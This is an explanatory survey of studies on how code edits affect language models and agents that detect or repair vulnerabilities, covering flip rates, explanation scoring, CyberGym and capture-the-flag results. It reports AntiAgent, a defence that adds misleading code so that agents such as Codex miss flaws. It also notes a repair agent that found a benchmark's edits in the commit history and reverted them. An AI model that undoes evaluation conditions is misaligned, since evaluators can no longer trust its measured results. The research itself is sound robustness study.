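A flip rate counts only the bottom row, so the top-right answer would count as stable. Its explanation is false, though, because the check already limits `memcpy` to 16 bytes. A developer who looked for the supposedly missing limit would find it in the code and might dismiss the warning.

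In the bottom-left answer, the explanation identifies the flaw but the verdict is wrong. Ullah and colleagues saw this in 2023 with Google's chat-bison on an unedited program. The program blocked semicolons in a command but not other characters an attacker could use. The model's explanation identified this gap, but its verdict was that the program was safe.

A changed explanation is weaker evidence of an error than a flipped verdict. Two opposite verdicts cannot both be right, but a function can have two flaws, and each explanation might correctly name one. Both explanations could also be wrong. The tester therefore has to know the true cause to judge the explanations, whereas a flipped verdict reveals an error even if the tester doesn't know the correct label. Explanations of safe code are even harder to check, because there is no single cause for the model to name.

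### Scoring an explanation

Evaluators usually write down the true cause as a reference and check whether the model's explanation agrees with it. For 48 of the 228 programs in SecLLMHolmes, three security experts wrote reference explanations of about 100 words and discussed them until they agreed. One of them then wrote the other 180. GPT-4 summarised each model's explanation, and Ullah and colleagues compared the summary with the reference by overlap in wording, by similarity between numerical representations of the two texts, and by asking GPT-4 whether the two agreed. An explanation had to pass at least two of the three comparisons.

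On 50 explanations checked by hand, word overlap gave the right result for 43 and GPT-4 for 48. Word overlap is a crude test because sentences that differ by one word can have opposite meanings, as in "The check leaves room for the zero byte" and "The check leaves no room for the zero byte". The vote did not clearly improve on GPT-4 alone, since a manual check of 100 examples found seven in which two comparisons agreed on the wrong result.

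Renaming also lowers the overlap when the reference mentions `buf[len]` and the model writes `tmp[n]`, even though both describe the same cause. The reference needs the same new names as the code, or the scoring will be biased against edited versions.

Lu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) used GPT-5 as the only automatic judge in *Evaluating and Enhancing the Vulnerability Reasoning Capabilities of Large Language Models*, later retitled *Beyond True or False*. For real vulnerabilities, GPT-5 also wrote the references, using vulnerability reports, patches and developers' discussions. Two of the researchers reviewed the references when GPT-5 was unsure or the sources conflicted. If GPT-5 confidently misread a vulnerability, it could repeat the mistake when judging and reject a correct explanation.

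Two of the researchers also checked 200 explanations that GPT-5 had rejected, and overturned six of the rejections. This 3% error rate doesn't measure how often GPT-5 accepted wrong explanations, which would make the models look better than they are. Anyone using a judge in an edit test should sample accepted and rejected explanations, for both original and edited code, and hide the judge's decisions from the reviewers.

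### Right verdicts with wrong reasons

Lu and colleagues tested ten models, from the three-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 to Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok-4. On real vulnerabilities and their patches, 36.4% of the models' correct verdicts rested on wrong reasoning. Grok-4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1 had F1 scores above 60% for verdicts alone, but below 50% when the explanation also had to be right. Even the best models reasoned correctly about both the vulnerable and patched versions in less than 30% of pairs.

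A model can often guess the right verdict because there are only two, and its explanation can sound convincing even when it is wrong. For example, one SecLLMHolmes program leaves too little room for ampersands. Google's codechat-bison correctly called it vulnerable, but said the program did not check the length of its input. The program does check the length, so a developer who added a second check would leave the flaw in place.

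Lu and colleagues read 200 wrong explanations, 20 from each model, and sorted the errors into 12 types:

- One type is looking at the wrong part of the code.
- Four are misreadings of the code: how data moves, which paths can run, what happens inside a function, and how functions affect one another.
- Four are faults in the argument: ignoring contrary evidence, mistaking a superficial feature for the cause, starting from a false assumption, and self-contradiction.
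- Three are faults in the writing: inventing facts about the code, imagining far-fetched attacks, and repeating irrelevant material.

One explanation can contain several of these errors. The claim that `memcpy` can overflow the buffer in `show_name` ignores the length check, and may also reflect `memcpy`'s bad reputation. GPT-5 sorted the rest of the wrong explanations into the same types, mostly misreadings and faulty arguments. The published breakdown is by model, so it does not show which errors become more common after an edit.

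### Scoring explanations of edited code

For their edit test, Lu and colleagues used 100 programs from the Juliet Test Suite, a public collection of small artificial programs with known flaws. They chose 20 for each of five types of weakness: command injection, integer overflow, uncontrolled use of resources, use of freed memory, and null-pointer errors. They applied 26 kinds of edit, including renaming, reordering, dead code, rewritten loops and new helper functions. They marked the lines responsible for each flaw and changed nothing in them except names. They then compiled the edited programs and had three language models, GPT-5, Claude 4 and DeepSeek-R1, vote on whether each was still equivalent to its original.

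A vote is weaker evidence than running the programs. One of the 26 edits adds a test for null arguments, which could repair a null-pointer flaw without touching the marked lines if it is placed before them. The study relies on the voting models to detect such a repair. The vote can miss small mistakes. In one of the study's examples, the original program fills an array with the number 5, but the edited program calls a helper that adds 6, so it fills the array with 11. This does not affect the flaw, which is that the program reads the array after freeing it.

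Most models identified that flaw in the original. After the edits, DeepSeek-V3 labelled the program safe, while Llama 3.1 8B reported that a helper might return an unsafe array size and cause a buffer overflow. Llama's answer would count as correct if only the verdicts were scored.

Reasoning F1, the study's main score, counts both answers as misses. It uses the usual F1 formula, but a vulnerable program counts as found only if the model calls it vulnerable and GPT-5 accepts the stated cause. A model can therefore no longer score 67% by flagging every program.

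The rule for safe programs is more lenient. If a model calls a patched program vulnerable, this counts as a false alarm only if GPT-5 also rejects its reasoning. Flagging the patched `show_name` over some unrelated concern could therefore go uncounted, but still reporting the off-by-one error would count. The rule is defensible because a patch fixes one flaw and the code may have others. However, a model with few recorded false alarms may still flag a lot of safe code.

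The table gives reasoning F1 before and after the edits, first with a basic prompt and then with one that names the type of weakness to look for.

| Model | Basic prompt | Prompt naming the weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 20.4 → 14.4 | 4.9 → 2.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 41.3 → 19.3 | 43.8 → 22.6 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 28.3 → 9.4 | 19.8 → 12.6 |
| GPT-3.5 | 50.5 → 11.9 | 67.3 → 47.1 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 51.8 → 12.0 | 68.9 → 44.2 |
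| Claude Sonnet 4 | 40.0 → 24.1 | 51.5 → 57.8 |
| QwQ-32B | 89.1 → 72.1 | 88.7 → 65.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 75.0 → 57.8 | 86.7 → 71.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69.1 → 22.9 | 96.0 → 80.0 |
| Grok-4 | 69.2 → 23.6 | 92.8 → 72.6 |

The average drops of 26.7% and 14.5% that Lu and colleagues report are in percentage points. In relative terms, the mean fell by half with the basic prompt, from 53.5 to 26.8, and by about a quarter with the other prompt, from 62.0 to 47.5.

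They conclude that naming the weakness helps a model focus on relevant code. But it also gives the model part of the explanation, so the model has fewer wrong causes left to give. Gemini and Grok-4 lost far less when the prompt named the weakness, while QwQ-32B lost more.

Claude Sonnet 4 is the only model whose score rose. Its precision and recall imply that it correctly explained 26 of 50 flaws before the edits and 41 of 52 afterwards, but its false alarms rose from 25 to 49. After the edits, it flagged far more programs overall, including nearly all the safe ones.

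With the basic prompt, correctly explained flaws fell from 281 to 129 across the ten models, while false alarms rose from 287 to 371. If the edits had mainly pushed verdicts towards "safe", false alarms should have fallen too. Many of the lost explanations therefore probably came from models that still answered "vulnerable" but gave a wrong cause, as Llama did. This cannot be confirmed from the published scores, because they do not include plain verdict scores for the edited programs.

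### Checking the size of the drop

The original and edited sets do not match exactly. The recall figures imply 50 vulnerable programs before the edits and 52 after. The precision figures imply at least 52 safe programs in the edited set, for a total of at least 104, although the study describes 100. If the two sets share 50 vulnerable programs, the two extra ones could change recall by at most four points, which is far too little to explain the average drop.

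Clues left in the original programs would be a more serious problem. Juliet's comments mark the flaws, and many of its function names contain "good" or "bad". Lu and colleagues removed revealing comments and print statements when preparing the edited set, but do not say outright that they did the same for the originals they tested. If they did not, the drop reflects both the edits and the loss of these clues.

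Two signs suggest that the originals were cleaned. The one original printed in the paper has no comments and a neutral function name, `func1`. Claude Sonnet 4 also scored only 40.0 on the originals with the basic prompt, and would probably have done better if comments had pointed to the flaws. But Juliet has been public for years, so the models may have seen the originals in training and found the edited versions harder to recognise.

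The edits are also heavy. In the printed example, one short loop becomes three, and simple numbers become calls to helper functions. Few developers would make such changes, so the drop is a poor estimate of how often routine maintenance would spoil an explanation.

### Lost verdicts and lost explanations

SecLLMHolmes is older, but it separately counts verdicts and explanations that were correct before an edit and wrong after it. The table totals these losses for the study's five best models, all from 2023, counting each prompt once.

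| Edit | Tests | Correct verdicts lost | Correct explanations lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven neutral edits | 1,176 | 61 (5.2%) | 85 (7.2%) |
| False function names | 336 | 93 (27.7%) | 93 (27.7%) |
| Safe use of `strcpy` or `strcat` | 168 | 11 (6.5%) | 42 (25.0%) |
| Other misleading edits | 420 | 42 (10.0%) | 49 (11.7%) |

False function names damaged verdicts and explanations equally. Adding safe uses of `strcpy` and `strcat` spoiled few correct verdicts but a quarter of the explanations, probably because the models still called vulnerable programs vulnerable but blamed the added function. This edit would look fairly harmless if only verdicts were measured.

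Some of the lost explanations may be missing rather than wrong, because the two Google models often gave no reason for their verdicts. This is unlikely to explain GPT-4's results, since it gave a reason for every verdict in Ullah and colleagues' tests on unedited programs. In 36 tests with `strcpy` or `strcat`, GPT-4 lost 14 correct explanations and three correct verdicts, so in at least 11 tests it lost a correct explanation without losing a correct verdict.

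The opposite happened with neutral edits when GPT-4 had step-by-step instructions. It lost 12 correct verdicts but only six correct explanations, so in at least six cases it lost a correct verdict without losing a correct explanation. In those cases, either the explanation had been wrong from the start, or GPT-4 still described the code correctly but drew a different conclusion.

Small differences in these counts mean little. The 34-billion-parameter Code Llama's results for the plain question appear twice by accident, and the two sets agree on every count of lost verdicts. But for the edit with safe uses of `strcpy` and `strcat`, one set has three lost explanations and the other has five. Either the explanations or their scoring varied. Explanation scores can therefore change even when verdicts do not, so an evaluator should rerun the unedited code and score those explanations with the same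 judge.

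## Agents that search whole repositories

An agent that searches a repository has to find the relevant code, sometimes among thousands of files, whereas a chat model that judges one function is given the code. *Cheap to Hypothesize, Costly to Verify* (2026) describes how an agent forms hypotheses from the source code and chooses which to verify. An edit can therefore hide a flaw just by making another part of the program look more suspicious. But an agent can also run the program, so it can sometimes catch its own mistakes.

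*CyberGym* sets the task at four levels. At level 0, the agent gets only the unpatched code. Level 1, the main task, adds a description of the flaw. Level 2 adds the sequence of function calls that led to a crash, and level 3 adds the patch. The agent can submit an input, see whether the program crashes, and try again.

The description seems to help a great deal. *Hardening JavaScript Programs against LLM-Based Vulnerability Detection* (Tian, Yu and colleagues, 2026) cites a success rate of 84.5% on CyberGym tasks for GLM-5.3 running in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool. Zhu and colleagues measured only 10.0% for the same combination on unedited code at level 0, which omits the description. They used a small selection of tasks and a tight budget, which may explain part of the gap.

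Level 0 suits a test of edits because the agent gets no description that could reveal the flaw. But if the agent finds a different, genuine flaw, the input it produces will usually crash the patched version too, and the run counts as a failure. Every program in the test is also vulnerable, so the results cannot show whether an edit causes false alarms on safe code.

### Refactorings taken from real commits

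Comparing neighbouring commits, such as the two from Mongoose where the agent found the flaw in only one, cannot show whether the result changed because of the edit or by chance. Zhu and colleagues therefore made their own edits and ran the agents several times on each version.

The researchers took their edits from a public collection of 702,062 commits. After discarding duplicates and very small changes, they had 1,196 commits in C and 851 in C++. They used a language model, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, to describe in general terms what each developer had done, such as moving repeated clean-up code into a helper. They then grouped these descriptions into 48 types of refactoring and used the 21 most common. Eleven change the program's structure, six are meant to make it more robust, and four are meant to make it faster.

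DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash then applied each refactoring to whole codebases, working from a short instruction and an example. The researchers rebuilt each edited program, ran its tests and replayed the original proof-of-concept input. If a check failed, the model tried again. Tian and colleagues object that, with this method, whether behaviour is preserved depends on each edit the model writes.

The objection matters most for refactorings that change how code handles memory, such as replacing fixed-size buffers with containers or raw pointers with objects that free their own memory. After such an edit, the replayed input may still trigger the flaw while some other inputs no longer do. The flaw would then be harder for anyone to trigger, so a lower success rate would not mean that the code's appearance had confused the agent.

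Six combinations of model and harness took the test. A harness is the program that runs the agent's loop and gives the model its tools. Each agent had three runs on each version of a task, with a budget of $2 or 100 steps per run. The table gives the share of runs that succeeded. (The edited figures for GPT-6 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5 and GLM-5.3 follow from the relative losses in the study.)

| Model | Harness | Original code | Mean over 21 refactorings |
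|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Codex | 63.3% | 36.8% |
| GPT-6 Sol | Codex | 53.3% | 32.2% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | DeepSeek Harness | 26.7% | 17.6% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Claude Code | 26.7% | 17.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Claude Code | 16.7% | 11.7% |
| GLM-5.3 | Claude Code | 10.0% | 6.2% |
| Mean | | 32.8% | 20.4% |

All six combinations did worse on refactored code. The amount of code changed did not explain which refactorings reduced performance most. Replacing raw pointers changed a median of 368 lines but caused the largest average loss, 62.7% in relative terms. Renaming with aliases, which keeps the old names available, changed a median of 7,215 lines and caused a smaller loss.

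Combining refactorings lowered success further. GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded in 33.3% to 36.7% of runs with each of three refactorings alone, and in 20.0% with all three together.

### How many tasks the results rest on

The study's appendix describes a sample of 186 tasks, one from each of 186 projects, but its table of edit sizes covers only 17 or 18 codebases per refactoring. The success rates suggest that even fewer tasks were run. For 16 of the 21 refactorings, every rate is a multiple of one thirtieth (63.3%, for example, is 19 out of 30), as are the rates on the original code. Rates from hundreds of runs would almost never all fall on such values. This pattern suggests 30 runs, which is ten tasks at three runs each. The rates for the other five refactorings are consistent with six to nine tasks.

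If the main results do come from ten tasks, the sampling error is large. For 30 independent runs with a success rate of 63.3%, the standard error is

√(0.633 × 0.367 / 30) ≈ 0.088,

or about 9 percentage points. But runs on the same task tend to have the same outcome. If all three always agreed, there would be only ten independent results and the standard error would be about 15 points. The 95% margin of error on the 63.3% is therefore somewhere between 17 and 30 points. The error in the difference between original and edited code is probably smaller, because both rates come from largely the same tasks.

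The drop is unlikely to be due to chance variation between runs. Zhu and colleagues ran GPT-5.6 Sol up to nine times on the original code and on six of the most damaging refactorings. Its success rate on the original code stayed between 62% and 65%, and the gap between original and refactored code stayed between 32.8 and 34.8 percentage points. GPT-5.6 Sol therefore probably finds these flaws less often after refactoring. But the repeated runs used the same ten tasks, so they cannot show how it would do on other software.

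Rankings of the refactorings are much less reliable. The three with the largest average losses (replacing raw pointers, replacing fixed buffers and extracting an abstract base class) all seem to have had fewer than ten tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol's success rate after raw pointers were replaced was 25.0%, apparently on eight tasks. Its original rate on those eight would be 54% if it had always solved the two missing tasks in their original form, and 79% if it had never solved them. The loss from this refactoring could therefore be anywhere from 29 to 54 points.

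Some refactorings seemed to help. Adding locks around shared data raised Claude Sonnet 5's success rate from 16.7% to 26.7% and Claude Opus 5's from 26.7% to 30.0%. With 30 runs per condition, Sonnet gained three successes and Opus gained one, so both gains could easily be due to chance. GLM-5.3 also improved under three refactorings, but it started with only three successes in 30 runs.

### Tasks chosen because the agent could solve them

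The researchers kept only tasks that GPT-5.6 Sol with Codex could solve within 20 minutes at extra-high reasoning effort. This is sensible in that a task no agent can solve cannot show a loss, but it biases the comparison in favour of the original code, because only that version was selected for the agent's success. If an agent's success depends partly on accidents of how the code is arranged, then rearranging code it has already solved will lower its success on average, even if the new arrangement is no harder in general. To check for this, an evaluator could also select tasks by success on an edited version and then test the original.

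An experiment by Zhu and colleagues with reversed edits fits this explanation. They applied four refactorings in both directions on four tasks, for example moving repeated code into a helper and moving a helper's code back to where it is used. GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded in 50.0% of runs on the original code.

| Refactoring | Success after the edit | Success after the reverse edit |
|---|---|---|
| Move shared code into a helper | 41.7% | 8.3% |
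| Replace nested branches with early exits | 25.0% | 16.7% |
| Add branches for platforms or versions | 25.0% | 0.0% |
| Move fixed calculations out of a loop | 16.7% | 33.3% |

Every edit lowered success in both directions. If helpers made flaws harder to find, removing them should have made flaws easier to find. The researchers conclude that the edit itself matters more than its direction. The agent may also have done best on the original code because it had already succeeded on that version. The rates are consistent with 12 runs each, so a single run changes a rate by 8.3 percentage points and the differences between rows mean little.

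### Simple edits and refactorings

Zhu and colleagues also gave GPT-5.6 Sol six simple edits of the kind that earlier studies used.

| Edit | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 63.3% |
| Reformat | 66.7% |
| Change `if`-`else` to `switch` | 65.0% |
| Remove comments | 58.3% |
| Insert dead code | 53.3% |
| Change loops to recursion | 31.6% |
| Rename identifiers | 23.3% |

These rates are consistent with about 60 runs each, which would give a standard error of at least 6 points. The effects of the first four edits are therefore hard to distinguish from no edit. Renaming and recursion clearly lowered success.

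The success rate averaged 49.7% after the simple edits and 36.8% after the refactorings, a contrast the study stresses. But renaming lowered the success rate more than any single refactoring, the worst of which left it at 25.0%. The gap between the averages depends on which edits are in each group. The renaming also may not have been neutral, since the researchers mention confusing variable names when explaining its effect. If some of the new names suggested the wrong purpose, the 40-point drop overstates the effect of ordinary renaming.

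The researchers argue that simple edits are easier to undo than refactorings, and they tested this by letting the agent rewrite the code before searching it. When they told it which edit had been made, its success rate rose by 25.9 points on simple edits but only 3.5 on refactorings. The 25.9-point gain cannot be an average over all six simple edits, because adding it to their average success rate of 49.7% would give a rate well above that on the original code. The gain probably covers only renaming and recursion, where success averaged about 27% and would have risen to about 53%. After the agent rewrote refactored code, its success rate was still 30.1 points lower than on the original code.

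### Budget, reasoning and types of failure

A larger budget helped more than the study's summary suggests. For the six refactorings in the repeated runs, GPT-5.6 Sol's success rate averaged about 30% at the usual $2 budget. It rose to about 42% at $4 and then levelled off, while success on the original code stopped improving at $2. Raising the budget to $8 cut the gap between original and refactored code from about 34 points to 19.8, a reduction of roughly two-fifths.

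Extra reasoning had less effect on the refactored code. On the original code, the success rate rose from 20.0% without reasoning to 63.3% at high effort, then fell to 58.3% at maximum effort, perhaps because long reasoning used up the fixed budget. On the refactored code, the highest rate was 33.2%, at maximum effort.

Zhu and colleagues examined 109 failed runs from six tasks that the agent had solved in their original form but failed in most refactored versions. In 20% of these runs the agent ran out of budget, and in the rest it stopped with an input that did not trigger a flaw. Failed runs averaged 7,091 tokens of output, compared with 8,685 for successful ones.

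The agent was told to test inputs and stop after a crash, so when it produced an invalid input, it may often have seen the input fail and given up, rather than mistaken it for a success. A user can disprove a false claim of success by running the input, but an agent that gives up may leave the impression that the code is safe. The 80% may also not hold for failures in general, because the six tasks are the ones on which refactoring did the most harm.

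### Agents that repair code

The drops are much smaller in *A Jagged Frontier* (Mahmud, Gupta and colleagues, 2026), which tests agents that fix bugs. It uses 54 tasks from SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro, two benchmarks in which an agent gets a codebase and a description of a problem. A repair succeeds if the project's tests pass afterwards.

The study tested four models in two harnesses on two benchmarks, for a total of 16 configurations. The mini-SWE agent harness gives the model only a command line, while OpenCode adds tools for searching and editing and can pass work to other agents. Each agent ran 20 times on the original version of every task and once on each of 20 edited versions. Each edited version combined three of 14 simple edits, such as renaming local variables, swapping branches and adding dead code.

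Average success fell in 13 of the 16 configurations, by at most 6.7 percentage points. In six of those, the drop was larger than chance would easily explain. Three of the 26 tasks accounted for about two-thirds of the 6.7-point drop.

The ranking of models by robustness changed with the harness. On SWE-bench Verified, Qwen 3.6 lost 0.2 points in mini-SWE agent and 5.5 in OpenCode, while MiniMax M2.5 lost 2.7 points in mini-SWE agent and 0.5 in OpenCode. Some of this change in ranking is probably chance, because most of the losses are small and the models are close together. Still, a model's robustness in one harness may not carry over to another. In the vulnerability experiment each model ran in only one harness, so the results cannot show whether a loss by GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex came from the model or the harness.

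Several differences could explain why the repair agents' success rates fell so little. The agents received a description of the problem, which narrows the search. The edits targeted a median of only about 7% of the source lines, and the renaming was mild, replacing local names with synonyms where possible. The tasks were also ones Claude Opus 4.5 had solved before. Success rates also leave out the extra work that edits can cause. On SWE-bench Verified, successful runs cost 4.0% to 22.9% more on edited code.

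Mahmud and colleagues also explain why they ran each edited version only once. Suppose an evaluator can afford *R* runs on edited versions of a task and makes *K* runs on each version. The variance of the estimated success rate is

(*K*σ² + ν) / *R*

where σ² is the variance in the chance of success between versions, and ν is the average random variation when the version stays the same. The result is smallest when *K* is 1, so each run should use a new version. This applies to the average effect of editing. To find out whether one particular edit changed the outcome, the evaluator still needs repeated runs on that edit.

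Agents can also notice a test's edits and undo them. In one case, MiniMax M2.5 found in the project's history that the latest commit had added the edits, and reverted them. Anyone testing agents should therefore hide the history of the edits. Zhu and colleagues took a similar precaution by resetting the modification times of edited files.

### Capture-the-flag challenges

*Capture the Flags* (Honarvar, Coppock and colleagues, 2026) found that renaming had almost no effect. A capture-the-flag challenge is a security puzzle in which the solver exploits or decodes a program to recover a secret text, called the flag. The researchers took 16 Python challenges and produced 24 versions of each, including the original, all solvable in the same way. They ran 13 model configurations, including Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, five times on each version, so every rate in the table covers 1,040 attempts.

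| Version | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Original | 98.0% |
| Renamed identifiers | 97.3% |
| Added comments | 97.0% |
| Added redundant conditionals or error handling | 95.1% |
| Added unused functions | 94.3% |
| Added loops that never run | 88.5% |
| All four additions | 64.0% |
| All four additions and renaming | 55.7% |
| Processed by an obfuscator | 28.4% |

Combining the four additions lowered the success rate to 64.0%, whereas it would have been about 82% if their effects were independent. The drop was larger even though the combined version used a limited amount of each addition to keep the program from growing too long.

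Renaming lowered scores by 0.7 points on the capture-the-flag challenges and by 40 points in the CyberGym experiment. Program size may explain the difference. An agent can read a capture-the-flag challenge in full, but in a large repository it often searches for words to decide which files to open. Renaming could then keep it from reading the flawed code at all. The repair study offers some support for this explanation. Claude Opus 4.5 searched one project for a word from the problem description and was misled by unused text that contained the same word.

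The challenges may also have been too easy to reveal a small effect. The researchers chose ones that earlier models could reliably solve, and in three of them the agent only has to run the supplied program, perhaps with some input, to get the flag.

Failed runs also ended differently in the two experiments. In Honarvar and colleagues' experiment, 97.9% of failed attempts reached the limit of 200,000 tokens, and only 1.1% ended after repeated wrong answers. Agents made nearly twice as many tool calls on code with all four additions as on the original. These edits mostly made the agents slower, so a larger budget might have let many failed attempts succeed. In the CyberGym experiment, most of the failed runs that the researchers examined ended before using up their budget.

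### Edits designed to mislead agents

Tian and colleagues searched for edits that target an agent's weaknesses, unlike refactoring or random edits. Their system, AntiAgent, is a defence for developers whose JavaScript programs attackers can read. It edits programs with known flaws, records how an agent analyses each version, and keeps the edits that make the agent miss or misreport the flaw. It then turns these edits into rules for new programs.

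The test ran four agents, including Codex and Claude Code, on 40 real applications averaging about 37,000 lines. AntiAgent reduced the number of vulnerabilities each agent detected by 52.0% to 60.7%. Claude Code found every vulnerability in the original programs but 45.0% of them in the edited versions. The edited programs passed all their projects' tests.

Many of these are misleading edits. In ua-parser-js, a library that identifies browsers and devices, an overlong input can make a text-matching step extremely slow. Codex found this flaw in the original code and confirmed it by running an input. AntiAgent then added code that makes a cleaned copy of the input but never uses it, and code that removes characters from the real input and later puts them back. Codex read both additions, concluded that the program had made the input safe, and reported nothing. It had also run its own check,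 but the result came from the unused copy and reinforced the wrong conclusion.

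## What a flip shows about how the model judges code

When Codex missed the flaw in ua-parser-js, its own record showed which added code had misled it. Most tests give the evaluator nothing but two verdicts, so the evaluator has to infer the cause of a flip. The usual reading is that flips prove reliance on surface features. The argument goes like this:

1. The edit left the program's behaviour and its flaw unchanged.
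2. The verdict changed, and such changes are more common than rerun disagreement would explain.
3. So the verdict depended on something other than behaviour.
4. The edit changed only surface features, so the model judges code by its surface features.

The argument is sound as far as step 3 if someone has checked the edits and rerun the original code. Step 4 goes further than the evidence. A model that can't run the program has to work out its behaviour from the text, as a human reviewer does. Suppose a reviewer misses the overflow in `show_name` after someone renames `len` to `q7`. The reviewer may have been judging by names all along, or may have tried to follow the code and lost track of which variable held the length. The verdict depended on the name in both cases, but the reviewer skipped the analysis only in the first.

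At least six explanations are compatible with a flip, and each makes a different prediction.

| Why the verdict flipped | What else should happen | Test |
|---|---|---|
| The model learned a correlation between text and label | Flips go in the direction that the training data would suggest | Add the suspected feature to some functions and remove it from others |
| The verdict was close to a coin toss | Flips cluster on functions where reruns disagree too | Run the original at least ten times and compare steady functions with unsteady ones |
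| The model recalled familiar code, and the edit broke the recall | Old, widely copied code flips more than new code | Make the same edits to code published after the model's training ended |
| The edit removed true information about the code's purpose | Uninformative names cause flips, but good synonyms do not | Try both kinds of name, or restore the information in a comment |
| The edited code looks unlike anything in training | Flips increase as the new text becomes less probable | Compare common and rare ways of making the same edit |
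| Added text diverts attention or lengthens the analysis | Flips increase with the amount of added text, whatever it contains | Vary the amount, and raise any limit on the length of the answer |

### Correlations between text and label

The clearest evidence of learned correlations comes from small, outdated detectors. Imgrund, Ganz and colleagues, in *Broken Promises* (2023), fine-tuned two language models, CodeT5+ and LineVul, on Big-Vul and then edited the test functions more and more heavily. For comparison, they trained ReVeal, which converts code into a graph of its structure before judging it. The table gives balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on vulnerable and safe functions, so guessing scores 50%.

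| Test code | CodeT5+ | LineVul | ReVeal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 94.6% | 93.1% | 63.6% |
| Reformatted in one of four styles | 59.0–59.2% | 57.7–59.0% | 63.4–63.6% |
| Comments removed and variables renamed at random | 50.7–54.2% | 49.5–50.4% | 62.3–62.9% |
| Obfuscated with extra statements, extra functions and rewritten numbers | 37.1–53.6% | 40.6–52.1% | 49.8–50.5% |

CodeT5+ dropped more than 35 points after reformatting alone, and several of the six explanations cannot account for this. The original verdicts were right over 90% of the time, so they were not random guesses. White space in C carries no information about what a variable is for. The reformatted code followed the Chromium, Mozilla, Google or LLVM style, so it should have looked ordinary. The choice of style also made almost no difference, which suggests that performance fell because the original layout was lost,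 not because the new one was unfamiliar. If vulnerable and safe functions in Big-Vul tended to have different layouts, the detectors could have learned to use layout to tell them apart.

Recall of training functions is harder to rule out. If many test functions closely resembled training functions, reformatting would have made them harder to recognise. Recall and a learned correlation would both explain why LineVul scored only 50% on functions from another collection. But a detector that stopped recognising code should fall to about 50%. CodeT5+ scored 37.1% on one set of obfuscated functions, so it must have responded to some feature that led it to wrong verdicts.

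Imgrund and colleagues also measure the problem with a single number. They assume that code has causal features, which make it vulnerable or safe, and artefacts, which merely tend to accompany one label in the training data. For each function, they average the detector's predictions over the different versions, giving more weight to versions that a language model finds more probable. They call the accuracy of the averaged predictions the causal accuracy, and define:

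confounding effect = (causal accuracy − original accuracy) / original accuracy

CodeT5+ had a causal accuracy of 59.1% and therefore a confounding effect of −38%. ReVeal's confounding effect was +1%.

"Causal accuracy" is too strong a name, because the method can only remove the influence of features that the edits change. For example, a detector might have learned the shortcut that functions which copy memory tend to be vulnerable, and no amount of reformatting or renaming would remove it.

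It is also difficult to identify the feature behind a particular flip. In an example from PHP, LineVul correctly flagged a function but gave the most weight to a harmless line that creates a matrix. Three pieces of text in that line, "float" and two pairs of braces, appeared together 198 times in vulnerable training functions and 67 times in safe ones. After Imgrund and colleagues rewrote some numbers and changed the layout, LineVul answered "safe". (The edited code writes zero as `0o0`, which was not valid in standard C at the time, so strictly speaking it would not compile.)

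The correlation is a plausible cause, but the weights are poor evidence for it. They come from the model's first layer, long before it reaches a verdict. Imgrund and colleagues trained three versions of CodeT5+, whose accuracy on the original functions ranged from 59.5% to 94.6%. The weights identified a flawed line equally often in all three, so they are of little use in explaining each version's verdicts. Changing only the matrix line would have been a better test.

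In *LLM-based Vulnerability Discovery through the Lens of Code Metrics*, Weissberg, Pirch and colleagues (2025) trained a conventional classifier using only 23 simple counts for each function, such as its number of loops, `goto` statements and local variables. On PrimeVul, the classifier had an F1 of 20.3%, compared with 20.7% for UniXcoder, the best of five fine-tuned language models. The number of local variables alone was enough to reach over 90% of the classifier's score.

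Equal scores do not prove that the language models were counting too, so Weissberg and colleagues ran further tests. They could reconstruct most of the counts from the models' internal states, and giving the models the counts as extra input improved F1 by less than 0.14 points on average. They then checked whether changes in each function's counts between neighbouring commits predicted changes in the model's output. The counts explained 42% of the variance for UniXcoder, 38% for PDBERT and 25% for LineVul, but almost none for CodeGen 2.5 and StarCoder 2, which have about seven billion parameters.

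Weissberg and colleagues call this a causal dependence, but commits often change what code does. A commit that adds five variables may also add a flaw, and the model could be responding to the flaw. Repeating the experiment with behaviour-preserving edits would settle which one it responds to. The near-zero results for the two larger models are also ambiguous. Weissberg and colleagues suspect that these models use other simple features, because a deeper analysis should have given the models better scores.

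The 23 counts also cannot explain the most common flips, because renaming a variable or adding white space leaves every count unchanged. Dead code does change the counts, because it adds branches and statements. If a model relies on such counts, dead code should push its verdicts towards "vulnerable" much more than a comment of the same length does.

### Verdicts close to a coin toss

An edit can affect every function equally and still flip only a few verdicts. Suppose an edit cuts the odds of a "vulnerable" verdict by 40%. If the model flagged a function 95% of the time before the edit, it will flag it 92% of the time afterwards. If it flagged a function 55% of the time, the rate will drop to 42%, and the model's usual verdict will change. The explanations can therefore combine, because a weak correlation can flip a verdict that was already uncertain.

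Verdicts in 2024 were often bad enough to make this plausible. *To Err Is Machine* (Steenhoek, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) tested 14 models, including GPT-4 and Gemini 1.0 Pro, on 386 vulnerable functions and their fixed versions. No model exceeded 55% balanced accuracy with any prompt. On average, the models gave both versions of a function the same verdict in 69.7% of pairs, got both right in 16.3% and got both wrong in 14.0%. When a patch changed the verdict, the change was in the right direction only 54% of the time.

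A model that answered "vulnerable" at random 81% of the time would give matching verdicts on about 69% of pairs. A model that gave the same verdict every time it saw the same function could produce the same figure if it relied on features that patches seldom change, so these numbers do not prove that the verdicts were random. Rerunning the model on each function would distinguish these two cases.

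Steenhoek and colleagues also read 300 of the models' responses. They found no errors in 44%, but in 43% the model had failed to find or understand an individual statement. Of the 159 explanations that discussed a bounds or null check, 80 were wrong. StarChat, for example, warned about a null pointer that the code had checked three lines earlier. These errors suggest weak analysis more than reliance on any one cue. A model that is unsure whether a check protects a buffer could easily change its verdict when the wording changes. However, Steenhoek and colleagues did not edit the code, so the connection with flips is an inference.

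Their error count may be slightly too high. They list as a mistake GPT-4's warning that a multiplication could exceed the limit for a 32-bit number, but GPT-4 was right about the arithmetic. The largest values the code allows give 32,767 × 32,767 × 8, or about 8.6 billion, which is roughly twice that limit.

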